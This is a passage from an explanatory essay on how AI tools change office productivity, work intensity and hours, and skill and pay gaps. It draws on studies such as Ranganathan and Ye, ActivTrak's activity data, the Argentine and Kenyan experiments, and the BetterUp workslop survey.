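| Everyone's value grows by half, everyone's cost to colleagues doubles | +11 | −3 | −4 |
| Everyone's value doubles, cost to colleagues stays the same | +18 | +1 | +23 |

If AI doubles everything that everyone on a team does, the total value of the team's work doubles too. The same reasoning holds for any multiplier, so equal amplification cannot turn a productive team into an unproductive one. The productive team is better off even though its busywork has also doubled, but anyone who looks only at the people producing the busywork will think that AI is doing harm.

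The total can turn negative if AI speeds up the Bs more than it speeds up A. For example, if A's job is to work out why customers are leaving, which takes judgement, AI might make A only 20% more productive. If the Bs mostly write documents, AI might triple their output. The team's total would then fall to −5.4. In general, if AI multiplies A's work by *a* and the Bs' by *b*, the total is 8*a* − 5*b*, which is negative whenever *b* is more than 1.6 times *a*.

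The same thing can happen without AI favouring either kind of worker. Together, the six people create 20 units of value and impose 17 units of cost on colleagues. If AI raises everyone's value by half but doubles the cost they impose, the team's net value falls from 3 to −4. There is some reason to expect cost to grow more than value, since the technical workers in METR's survey gained more speed than value, and the burden on readers may depend more on the amount of output than on its value.

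Even if AI doubles useful work and busywork equally, the load on colleagues rises from 17 units to 34, and the gain is real only if they have the hours to handle it.

Lütke's own habits are a counterexample to the idea that judgement stays slow while documents get faster to produce. For a hard decision, he has AI agents examine the question as five or six different experts, using several models, and then combine the results. He gets the analysis in half an hour for $15 or $20, and says he would otherwise have spent a month on it. He still makes the decision himself, but AI now does most of the work leading up to it. If AI tripled A's output as well as the Bs', the team would be at +9.

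### How many jobs cost more than they add

The model's assumption that five out of six workers do more harm than good is a strong one. The anthropologist David Graeber came closest to defending it. In a 2013 essay and in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he argued that a large share of jobs, many of them in offices, are so pointless that even the people who hold them cannot justify them. One type of pointless job he described was the "taskmaster", who invents unnecessary work for others. He drew on a YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

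Soffia, Wood and Burchell tested Graeber's claims about pointless jobs in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2021), using large European surveys of working conditions. Only 4.8% of workers in the European Union in 2015 said they rarely or never felt they did useful work, and the share had been falling, although Graeber thought pointless jobs were multiplying. Refuse collectors and cleaners, whose work Graeber considered essential, were among the more likely to feel useless. The researchers attributed the feeling largely to bad management. Walo (2023) found some support for Graeber in American data, where people in finance, sales and management were more likely to call their jobs useless even after allowing for working conditions.

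Workers who feel useless don't necessarily reduce their team's output. A bored clerk may do no harm, while a taskmaster may be very proud of the forms that colleagues have to fill in. But suppose that the share of workers who reduce output overall is also about one in twenty. A group of 19 As and one B produces +151 without AI and +179.4 with the same unequal multipliers that lowered the output of the team of six.

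### When one person does both kinds of work

The argument is more convincing about tasks than about types of people. Schillace, who was using AI to get more done, almost sent his colleagues a paper they didn't need. Most office workers do some work that others welcome and some that others merely have to deal with, so few will be an A or a B all week.

Whether faster busywork does any harm depends on what limited the amount of it before. If a regulator requires one compliance report a month and AI cuts the writing from five hours to one, the author saves four hours, and readers still get one report a month that takes them no longer to read. Nobody sets a limit on strategy papers or "quick updates". Their number was limited mainly by the time they took to write, so faster writing will probably lead to more of them.

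AI can also reduce the work for recipients by summarising what arrives, filtering it or drafting replies. The time that workers saved on email in the Copilot trial is an example, though few of the people writing to them had the tool. If everyone's value doubles while the total burden on colleagues stays the same, as in the last row of the table, the team goes from +3 to +23, and even the Bs add more value than burden. A company could also change the system that Schillace disliked, so that an AI compiled the chief executive's digest from existing records without interrupting anyone.

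Schillace repeats a joke about turning an outline into an email and then turning the email back into an outline. This wastes fairly little time, since the sender and the reader each spend a few minutes. The reader ends up with roughly the original outline, plus any mistakes from the two conversions.

A summary helps less when somebody has to answer for the result. Lütke's main reservation about AI is that machines can't take responsibility, so a person still has to approve a change to the software that shops run on, and ought to understand it first. DORA suggests having AI review changes first and point out the risky parts, which should make the human review quicker. But if a review takes 20 minutes instead of an hour and four times as many changes arrive, the reviewer spends a third more time on reviews.

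## The case that time saved turns into more work

The reviewer works longer because colleagues send four times as many code changes. People who use AI can also add to their own workload. When a task takes one hour instead of three, they may do it more often, try jobs they used to leave to specialists, or start something in the evening that could have waited. *Work intensification* means a faster pace, a wider range of tasks or longer hours in the same job. If AI intensifies work, part of the extra output comes from people working harder, which could happen to both strong and weak performers.

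Whether faster tasks lead to shorter or longer hours depends on how many more tasks people take on:

hours worked = number of tasks × hours per task

Suppose a programmer builds ten small features a week at four hours each, for a total of 40 hours. If AI halves the time per feature, building ten takes 20 hours, but building 25 takes 50. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 prediction that more efficient steam engines would increase the demand for coal.

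The formula leaves out how demanding each hour is. Suppose someone used to chat or stare out of the window while a program ran, and now spends those minutes checking another AI's output. They are working harder but not longer, so a study that measures only hours would miss the change.

### What Ranganathan and Ye observed at one company

The best-known evidence that AI intensifies work comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the Haas business school at UC Berkeley. From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees, which paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. They published early findings in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026.

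The researchers observed people at work two days a week and interviewed about forty of them in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Ye also sat in on meetings. She asked interviewees what they now attempted that they would not have tried before, and how they felt at the end of the day. She told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the business school, that the study began without a hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it.

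Ranganathan and Ye found that work intensified in three ways. First, people took on tasks that others would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers did engineering tasks. AI made it easy to get started in an unfamiliar field, so a designer could try making a small change that once required asking an engineer.

Engineers then had to review and correct their colleagues' AI-assisted code, coach people who were relying on AI to program, and finish changes that others had left half done. Much of this happened in chat threads or quick conversations at someone's desk, so it was easy to overlook when planning the engineers' time. If a designer spends two hours on a change that an engineer would have made in one, and the engineer spends half an hour fixing it, the company has used two and a half hours instead of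 one. That may still be worthwhile if the designer would otherwise have waited two weeks for an engineer.

Second, work spread into lunch breaks, evenings and the few minutes before a meeting. Sending a prompt takes seconds, so it hardly feels like work. But the answer usually leads to another prompt, and people who do this often enough no longer have any real breaks.

Third, people kept several pieces of work going at once. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version, and others ran several agents in parallel or revived tasks they had long put off. They had to keep switching their attention to check on each one. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, recognised this from his own programming. He often works on two or three projects in parallel and gets a lot done, but has almost no mental energy left after an hour or two.

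Ye describes how these habits can become hard to give up. People who can do more produce more, and their colleagues and managers get used to the higher output. The extra effort becomes the standard, which puts pressure on everyone to expand their work again, without anyone having to order it. She also expects the constant switching and lost rest to lead to worse judgement and more errors, so some of the additional output may need correcting later.

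This kind of study is good for finding out how work changes, including in ways a survey designer wouldn't have thought to ask about. It is much weaker evidence of how large or common the changes are. The company was in the technology industry, where people are unusually keen on AI, and the study had no similar company without AI for comparison. Ranganathan and Ye described heavier workloads but didn't estimate how many hours AI had added. A growing company might also have widened people's jobs for other reasons.

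Other research gives some support to the claim that supervising AI is tiring. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) covers a Boston Consulting Group survey in which people who had to watch AI tools closely reported mental fatigue. Those who used up to three tools said they had become more productive, while those who used four or more reported a decline. But most of the frequent users in Gallup's poll noticed no change in mental effort, so the strain may fall mainly on people who manage several tools or agents at once.

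### What ActivTrak's activity logs show about hours

ActivTrak sells software that lets employers monitor what their staff do on computers. Its *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (March 2026) compares the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. Every category of activity rose by at least 27%.

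These figures are hard to take at face value. If the categories covered most of a seven-hour day, an increase of at least 27% in each would add nearly two hours of work. Yet among all 163,638 employees in ActivTrak's data, 80% of whom used AI, productive time rose by only 19 minutes a day between 2023 and 2025. The categories may have covered only a small part of the day, the people who started using AI may also have moved into busier jobs, or the software may have started recording more of what they did. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations from the effect of AI.

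The randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot, in which time spent on email fell, is better evidence. But at the time of the trial, far fewer of the people writing to AI users had such tools themselves.

In ActivTrak's wider sample, which includes both users and non-users of AI, the average workday shrank by 2%, from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025. The share of employees whom ActivTrak classes as overworked fell from 12% to 7%.

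But the shorter workday may have been busier. Productive time rose by 19 minutes while the workday shrank by nine, so the time for everything else fell by 28 minutes, from about 2 hours 36 minutes to 2 hours 8 minutes. This fits Ye's observation about disappearing pauses. However, "productive" depends on how ActivTrak classifies the programs people use, and some of the lost 28 minutes may have been wasted time. Futurism's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever* reports that focused work also declined by 9% among AI users while staying flat among non-users.

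ActivTrak published a second analysis, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), in late October. It covered 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between April and September. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on how much they used AI. Non-users' workdays averaged 7.6 hours, which is 48 to 90 minutes shorter.

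These figures measure the *span* of the workday, which includes breaks. Someone who stops at five and sends one prompt at half past six could add 90 minutes to the span with two minutes of work. The prompt might be an unwelcome intrusion into the evening, or it might let a parent finish something after collecting a child from school.

Heavy users, who used AI for more than 45 minutes a day in at least five sessions, did 18 minutes more work outside scheduled hours than non-users. Such work made up almost the same share of the day in both groups, 32.3% and 31.9%. If both percentages are shares of the span, the heavy users' days lasted about 8.4 hours, at the bottom of the range for AI users. That would mean the people who used AI most did not have the longest days, although they should have if AI made the days longer.

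An earlier ActivTrak analysis, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), also found shorter days among the heaviest AI users. It followed 120,620 people from late 2025 to the middle of 2026. Workdays spanned 6 hours 46 minutes on average for those who had built AI most deeply into their work, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for moderate users. Altemus concluded that deep use of AI shortens workdays, but the heaviest users were only 2% of the workforce and may have had shorter days to begin with.

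| ActivTrak analysis | Comparison | Difference in workday |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI users and non-users | 8 minutes longer for AI users |
| March 2026 | All employees, 2025 and 2023 | 9 minutes shorter in 2025 |
| Mid-2026 | Deepest and moderate AI users | 19 minutes shorter for the deepest users |
| October 2026 | AI users and non-users | 48 to 90 minutes longer for AI users |

The first figure in the table comes from ActivTrak (2025). AI users' average spans were more than an hour longer in ActivTrak's October 2026 analysis than in its mid-2026 one, so ActivTrak was probably looking at different kinds of workers or measuring their days differently. The tools had also changed a great deal between the 2025 and October 2026 analyses, so AI use might have started to lengthen the day much more.

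Gil (2026) points out in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* that another explanation for the longer days is that busy people are more likely to adopt AI. This probably explains at least some of the difference. Gallup found that managers and leaders use AI more often than other employees, and they probably already worked longer days before AI. A difference-in-differences comparison would deal with this problem better.

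ActivTrak also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its March release, the company said that most companies lack reliable data on how AI is changing work, and its software provides such data. This is a reason to be careful with its interpretations, although it has published results both for and against the idea that time saved turns into more work.

Interested sponsors are a problem for surveys too. In the October poll commissioned by the time-tracking company Hubstaff and covered by EconoTimes, 46% of AI users said they had to handle more work after they started using it. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* reports more cheerful results from a survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers by Zoom, which sells AI tools for meetings. In that survey, 76% of AI users said they saved at least half an hour a day, and 70% said AI helped them step away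 from their screens. But the figure that best fits the headline, 80%, is the share who said they *would* use the time for a proper break. Three-quarters of all respondents still ate lunch at their desks while working.

### Time diaries and who gets the extra output

Jiang and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, in which a government interviewer asks people to account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. The data don't depend on employers' software or on people's opinions of AI, and they include work done at home in the evening, paid or unpaid. The main sample contains 124,385 people interviewed between 2004 and 2023. It excludes the technology industry so that the results cover people who use AI rather than those who develop it.

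Because the diaries don't record whether a person used AI, the researchers estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by having a language model compare descriptions of its tasks with about 9,000 influential AI patents. Management analysts ranked near the top, and barbers and dancers near the bottom. To study the effect of ChatGPT, they used another team's ratings of how much it could help with each occupation's tasks, and compared changes in working time between 2022 and 2023.

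The table shows how many more hours a week people work in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

| Comparison | Additional hours a week |
|---|---|
| Change after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023 | 3.75 |
| Between occupations, 2004 to 2023 | 2.25 |
| Within occupations as their exposure changed, 2004 to 2023 | 1.15 |

The second estimate could be partly due to analysts and managers working longer than barbers for reasons unrelated to AI. The third avoids this problem by tracking changes in hours within each occupation, and it is half as large. Most of the period studied came before generative AI, so these two estimates mainly concern older technologies such as speech recognition and image analysis.

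The ChatGPT estimate is more relevant but seems too large. Even in May 2026, American workers used generative AI during only 6.3% of their work hours, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. It is hard to see how ChatGPT could have added 3.75 hours to the gap between more and less exposed occupations in its first year, when fewer people used it. Other changes to office jobs in 2023, such as employers calling people back from remote work, may have contributed. The increase was also limited to occupations with a normal week of less than 45 hours, so AI did not seem to lengthen the longest weeks.

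To explain why a more productive person might work longer, Jiang and colleagues used a standard model of how an employer motivates a worker. Pay has a fixed part and a part that depends on output:

pay = α + β × output

Here α is the fixed part of the worker's pay and β is the worker's share of each additional dollar of output. Suppose β is 10% and an hour of work produces $50, so another hour earns the worker $5. If AI raises the hour's output to $60, the worker earns $6 and has more reason to stay late. AI can also raise β. Employers hesitate to tie pay closely to output when output depends heavily on luck, because workers dislike the risk. If AI monitoring shows effort more clearly, the employer might raise β to 15%, and another hour would then earn the worker $9.

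A third part of the model works in the opposite direction. People who become better off usually want more free time, so workers who capture much of the gain should cut their hours, or at least increase them less. Workers who capture little of the gain don't have this reason to work less.

The researchers tested each part. Hours rose more where AI mainly assisted people than where it replaced them. After the shift to remote work in 2020, employees in jobs more exposed to AI monitoring worked about 2.2 more hours a week, by the same kind of comparison as in the table. Self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such increase, which makes it less likely that a general change in remote jobs caused the result.

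Hours also rose less where workers had more bargaining power. In the labour markets where employers found it hardest to keep staff, the increase was 2.9 hours a week smaller than elsewhere, about as large as the whole effect of having a job that AI assists. Workers seemed to fare better when their employer had little competition, perhaps because it could keep prices up and had more profit to share. Jiang and colleagues argue that where competition was strong, much of the gain went to customers.

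Workers did gain something, since hourly pay was higher in occupations that AI assisted more. But in Glassdoor reviews, people in jobs more exposed to AI rated their work-life balance lower, by 0.025 points on a five-point scale. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that higher pay did not make workers better off overall, but such a small difference is weak evidence. The link between bargaining power and hours is more persuasive, although it too comes from comparing occupations rather than observing who used AI.

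### How hours can rise without showing up in payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in recorded hours among Danish workers who used chatbots. Their data show who used AI, which is a major advantage over the American diaries. But payroll records only include hours that an employer pays for or writes into a contract, so a salaried analyst with a 37-hour contract who starts working with a chatbot after dinner is still recorded as working 37 hours.

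Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* gives a theoretical reason to expect this kind of unpaid work. Workers sometimes like a task enough to spend their own time on it, so two jobs with the same payroll can involve different amounts of work. An employer can require a minimum amount of time on a task but can't easily stop someone from doing more. In Gans's model, this gives firms another reason to automate enjoyable tasks, because people would otherwise spend too long on them.

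But unrecorded hours can't fully explain the conflict, because Jiang and colleagues found that hours also rose among workers paid by the hour, whose extra time should normally appear in the payroll. The conflict may also reflect differences between Denmark and the United States. Danish collective agreements limit what employers can ask for, and in the American data, workers with more bargaining power increased their hours less.

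Work could also become more intense without taking more hours. Most of what Ranganathan and Ye saw could have happened within an ordinary working day, as people filled their pauses with work and did several tasks at once. Payroll records and time diaries would not show this, because a diary entry of "work, 2 to 5 p.m." looks the same whether the afternoon was leisurely or frantic. The evidence that AI makes work more intense is therefore compatible with the Danish results, but the claim that it adds an hour or more to everyone's day is much harder to defend.

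### When more work is a benefit

More work can leave a person better off. Suppose a freelance consultant does four projects a week, each of which takes ten hours, and charges $1,000 for each. AI cuts the time per project to five hours, and the consultant takes on nine. The week grows from 40 hours to 45, but income rises from $4,000 to $9,000, and most people would be glad of the change. A salaried employee who goes from four projects to nine also works five more hours, but gets nothing for them unless a raise, a bonus or a better job follows.

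Workers do sometimes move on to better jobs. Jiang and colleagues found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were somewhat more likely to leave for a larger firm or a more senior role, while dismissals and other involuntary departures did not change significantly. A designer who has learned to code with AI may end up better off even after a year of unpaid extra work.

Some people also have too little to do. ActivTrak estimated that 23% of employees were at risk of disengagement in 2025, up from 19%, and its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) describes them as people whose capacity their employer isn't using. Many of them would probably welcome more varied work. But someone whose week is already full has to take time for extra work from other activities. In the diaries, that time came mostly from relaxing, socialising and travel, while time spent on television and games barely changed.

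Choice matters too, but it can be hard to tell whether a person still has one. An employee might build a sales dashboard in March because it is fun, and find by June that the boss expects an updated version every Monday. A useful test is whether the employee could stop without being penalised. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, people often took on more work without anyone asking. That work was voluntary at first, but Ye's account of rising expectations suggests it might not stay that way.

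Enjoyment is also an unreliable guide to how AI affects workload. Ye was most surprised that people talked about momentum and new abilities when they discussed prompting and experimenting, but some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work over a longer period. Willison has spoken to people who lose sleep because they can't resist building another feature with "just one more prompt".

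## Whether strong or weak contributors gain more

In the customer-support, writing and consulting experiments, AI usually helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. If the same is true of whole jobs, AI makes more people competent and existing skill matters less. If stronger workers gain more, most of the benefit goes to people who were already creating most of the value.

The economist Imas suggests in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that AI narrows skill gaps in experiments in large part because researchers assign the tasks and give everyone the same access. When researchers relax either condition, people who already have the judgement to use AI well tend to gain more.

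### What a fixed task leaves out

Lichtinger's objection that junior and senior staff do different work matters most where AI could replace the juniors. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients and decides on strategy. If both write a memo with AI in an experiment, the associate will probably improve more. But AI may be good enough at memos for the firm to need fewer associates, and the experiment can't measure this because every memo in it is assigned to a person.

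Most participants also already had the job. A trial among employed consultants leaves out people the firm decided not to hire and outsiders who could now do the work with AI. These two omissions could bias the findings in opposite directions. In a model by Lichtinger and a co-author, AI widened pay gaps by raising productivity most in occupations that need a lot of expertise, but it also narrowed them by making those occupations easier to enter.

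Even on a fixed task, the result depends on how AI's contribution combines with the person's. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, a theoretical model, assume that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, because a novice and an expert who ask for a draft get much the same draft:

output = the person's own contribution + AI's contribution

Suppose an expert produces 20 units a day and a novice 10. If AI adds 20 units to each person's output, they produce 40 and 30. The novice goes from half of the expert's output to three-quarters, but the expert is still 10 units ahead. If AI instead doubles each person's output, they produce 40 and 20, and the expert's lead grows to 20 units. Chen and Meng expect something closer to the second pattern in analytical work such as complex legal strategy, where AI amplifies an experienced person's judgement.

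### People with different levels of education

Colleagues in the same occupation tend to have similar education, because employers select for it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compares people whose education differs more. Its participants were 1,174 adults in Argentina, recruited through survey companies in late 2025. Of these, 654 had completed more than half of a university or other postsecondary degree. The other 520 had finished high school but completed less than half of such a degree, or had never started one.

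Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They had to work through several sources of information and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Cruces and colleagues randomly chose who could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They paid the best performers about $18 in gift cards, more than 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage, so the stakes were fairly high for a 20-minute task.

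Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average better-educated person did better than about 71% of the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the better-educated group's by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139.

Part of the gap between less educated and better-educated people returned when everyone answered questions about the problem without AI immediately after the task. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better on these questions than less educated people who had not, but they scored 0.2 standard deviations below better-educated people who had used it. People who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had worked hard.

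In the chat logs, better-educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and used it in a more structured way, which may be why they stayed slightly ahead. This is some evidence that not everyone gets the same draft from the assistant.

### Who uses AI at work

Workplaces are less equal than the AI group in Argentina, where everyone had the same assistant and a reason to use it. The Financial Times' *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens* reports a poll of about 4,100 American and British workers in February and March 2026. More than 60% of the best-paid workers used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. Focaldata (2026), which ran the poll, found that fewer than one in five workers overall used AI daily.

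A rough calculation with the Argentine scores shows how much this could matter. The scores are in standard deviations, with zero set at the less educated group's average without AI.

| Who uses AI | Less educated | Better educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Everybody | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| 16% of the less educated, 60% of the better educated | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Only the better educated | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

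The third row is based on the poll's figures for low and high earners and on the assumption that daily users get the full benefit and everyone else gets none. In that case, a tool that would close three-quarters of the gap if everybody used it instead widens the gap by more than half. The gap narrows only if the less educated use AI at least two-thirds as often as the better educated.

In the poll, however, use differed mainly between occupations. Junior lawyers, accountants and software developers used AI about as much as senior ones, and all of them used it much more than people in lower-paid occupations in the same industries. In a follow-up, the Financial Times' *Will AI widen inequality between workers?* argues that the poll is therefore compatible with the experiments, because AI can narrow the gaps among call-centre workers and among consultants while widening the gap between the two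 occupations.

People who use AI often don't necessarily gain from it, and many lower-paid jobs have few tasks it can help with. The difference in use may also shrink. Economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey told the Financial Times that personal computers also spread unevenly at first. Occasional use of AI already seems more equal than daily use. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites US census data showing that 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the past two months, compared with 42% in those earning under $25,000.

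### When people choose what to do with the advice

The best evidence that AI can help the strong and hurt the weak comes from small businesses in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 business owners from May to November 2023. They gave 322 of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and gave the other 318 owners links to business training guides. Owners could ask the adviser anything about their business, and it typically replied with three to five suggestions. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their sales and profits three times before the trial and four times during it.

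On average, AI made no clear difference. Among owners whose businesses had been below the median, those with AI did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among owners above the median, those with AI did about 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. If AI had no effect, a gain that large would turn up about 7% of the time, and a loss that large less than 1% of the time.

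Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked for help about equally often, sending a median of nine and eight messages respectively, and received similar advice. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, owners of weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or advertise, which lowered their margins or raised their costs. Owners of stronger ones picked ideas that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories at a cybercafe or selling cold sodas to waiting customers at a car wash.

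The researchers conclude that the stronger owners had better judgement, but the data on price cuts and advertising only partly support this. Without AI, 41% of owners of weaker businesses reported discounts or advertising, and AI raised this by about 12 percentage points, to 53%. But 55% of owners of stronger businesses reported doing so without AI, and their businesses were doing well, so discounts and advertising can't be harmful in themselves. They may have been a poor fit for the weaker businesses, or those businesses may have had less money to survive a failed price cut, in which case their owners' judgement could have been just as good.

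Other studies that Cruces and colleagues review also found larger gains for stronger contributors. Among more than 160,000 software developers, experienced ones got most of the gains, and in a university debating competition, AI helped the better debaters more. The developer result conflicts with the three field experiments on coding assistants in which less experienced developers gained more.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in a university course, suggests an explanation for the mixed results. AI narrowed gaps between strong and weak users where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. Inexperienced sales agents at an online retailer, for example, gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. AI widened gaps or did harm where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. The Argentine participants also had to decide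 this, but they had all the facts they needed on the screen, whereas an AI adviser on WhatsApp had only what the shop owner typed.

This explanation also suggests that the Kenyan result might not last. An AI with access to a shop's accounts could detect that the shop can't afford a discount, so the owner would need less judgement to avoid a bad idea.

### AI as an adviser and AI as a worker

In all of these experiments, AI helped a person who still did the work. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a mathematical model to ask what changes when AI can do the work alone. They rank people by knowledge from 0 to 1, so someone at 0.5 can solve half of the problems that come up. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try each problem first. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who help when a worker is stuck. Each request takes up some of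 the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer either. One solver can support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers, where z is the workers' knowledge and h is the time one request takes, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. If h is one half, a solver can support four workers who can solve half of their problems, or ten who can solve 80%.

The model's equations give the following earnings when people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, h is one half, and AI can solve half of all problems. Each solved problem is worth 1.

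| | Least knowledgeable person | Person who knows as much as AI | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| AI only gives advice | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.52 |
| AI can also work alone | 0.29 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

When AI only gives advice, the least knowledgeable people gain most because they get help almost for free instead of sharing their output with a human solver. The most knowledgeable person loses a little because AI competes with human solvers.

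When AI can also work alone, the most knowledgeable person supervises four AI workers instead of people. Together they solve four problems worth 1 each, and renting the AI costs 2, so the supervisor keeps 2. The least knowledgeable people lose because the best solvers now work with AI, which leaves less able solvers to help them. Someone who knows as much as AI also loses, because a firm can rent AI to do the same work. The most knowledgeable person used to earn 4.4 times as much as the least knowledgeable, and now earns 6.9 times as much.

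Who gains changes again as AI improves. If autonomous AI can solve as many problems as human solvers, its advice is good enough that the least knowledgeable people also gain. If it can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose.

Ide and Talamàs point out that the levelling studies tested AI as an adviser and may not apply to AI that works alone. That is a good reason not to apply results from 2023 directly to the agents of 2026, though most AI systems are still somewhere between advising and working alone. Their model simplifies a lot by reducing knowledge to a single number that employers can see and assuming that everybody finds work.

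### How a smaller gap on a task can mean a larger gap in pay

People also differ in which tasks they can do. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model AI as a tool that changes which tasks a worker can do. They find that total productivity depends heavily on tasks that few people can do, because these are bottlenecks for everything else. Inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

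Suppose every report at a research firm needs one day of analysis and one day of writing. Eight of the firm's ten employees can only write, and two do the analysis, so the firm finishes two reports a day. An AI tool that doubled everyone's writing speed and made the worst writers as good as the best would not increase the number of reports. A tool that let three of the writers do analysis would raise output to five a day. It would also narrow the pay gap, since analysts would be less scarce and fewer people would compete to write.

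Productivity and inequality can also rise together. If AI lets one of the writers do analysis, the firm finishes three reports a day. But if it also lets many outsiders write well enough to be hired, the remaining writers face more competition and may earn less. Agrawal and colleagues also find that AI raises productivity more and inequality less when more people have the expertise to use it.

A gap in performance can shrink while the gap in pay grows. Suppose a junior employee's bids for contracts score 5 out of 10 and a senior colleague's score 8. With AI, they score 8 and 9. The senior also chooses which contracts the firm bids for, and choosing well adds an average of $2,000 to the value of each bid. If AI lets the firm write 30 bids a year instead of ten, the value of those choices rises from $20,000 to $60,000 a year.

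The gap in writing has shrunk by two-thirds, but the senior's judgement is worth three times as much and shapes three times as many bids. The firm has good reason to raise the senior's pay but less reason to raise the junior's, because anyone else it hired could now write a bid that scores 8.

The extra value doesn't have to go to the senior worker either. In Chen and Meng's model, as skill differences matter less, value moves to things AI can't copy, such as a company's private data or distribution network. A few firms own most of these, so overall inequality can rise even as individual performance becomes more equal. Chen and Meng stress that their model doesn't show whether this will happen.

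### Improving, choosing well and burdening colleagues

Arguments about whether AI favours strong or weak workers often mix up who improves most at a given task, who chooses better tasks, and who takes up more of their colleagues' time. Weaker workers usually improve most at tasks that AI does reliably. The Kenyan trial suggests that stronger people make better choices about what to do with AI, though having healthier businesses may explain part of the difference.

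None of these studies measured the burden on colleagues. The support agents worked mostly alone, strangers graded the Argentine replies, and the Kenyan owners ran their own businesses. People who improve at a task may still create more work for their colleagues. For example, a weak writer whose emails become clearer with AI may also send many more of them.

To find out whether strong or weak workers burden their colleagues more when they use AI, researchers would need to run an experiment on whole teams. They would first measure how much useful work each person does and how much of their colleagues' time it takes. Then they would randomly assign each team to one of four groups, in which AI goes to nobody, the stronger half of the team, the weaker half, or everyone. People would choose their own work as usual for several months, while the researchers recorded how long colleagues spent reading,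 querying and redoing each person's work, including fixing errors found later. Managers or clients who didn't know which teams had AI would judge what the work was worth.

Such an experiment would also test the earlier six-person example, in which AI makes the team worse off only if its multiplier for the Bs' work is more than 1.6 times its multiplier for A's. Researchers could estimate both multipliers by comparing teams where only the stronger half had AI with teams where only the weaker half did. The teams without AI would probably be the hardest to recruit, since many developers in METR's second trial were already unwilling to work without it.

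## How much work AI users pass to their colleagues

Nobody has yet run an experiment on whole teams, so most claims about how much work AI users pass on come from one survey. In August and September 2025, researchers from BetterUp and Stanford asked American desk workers about the workslop they had received. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) presented the results in the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. They estimated that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year, a figure The Next Web repeated in mid-2026 in *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*.

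### What the workslop survey found

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% of the 1,150 full-time workers surveyed had received workslop in the past month. On average, respondents judged 15.4% of the work they received to be workslop and lost 1 hour 56 minutes to each incident. Fifty-three percent admitted sending some themselves.

Peers were the largest source of workslop, sending 40% of it, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Another 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% from managers to their staff. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports that 54% of managers received it, compared with 38.5% of other employees. That page gives a sample of 1,004 people and a loss of 1 hour 51 minutes per incident. These figures differ from those reported elsewhere, perhaps because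 BetterUp wrote the page before all the answers were in, but not by enough to matter.

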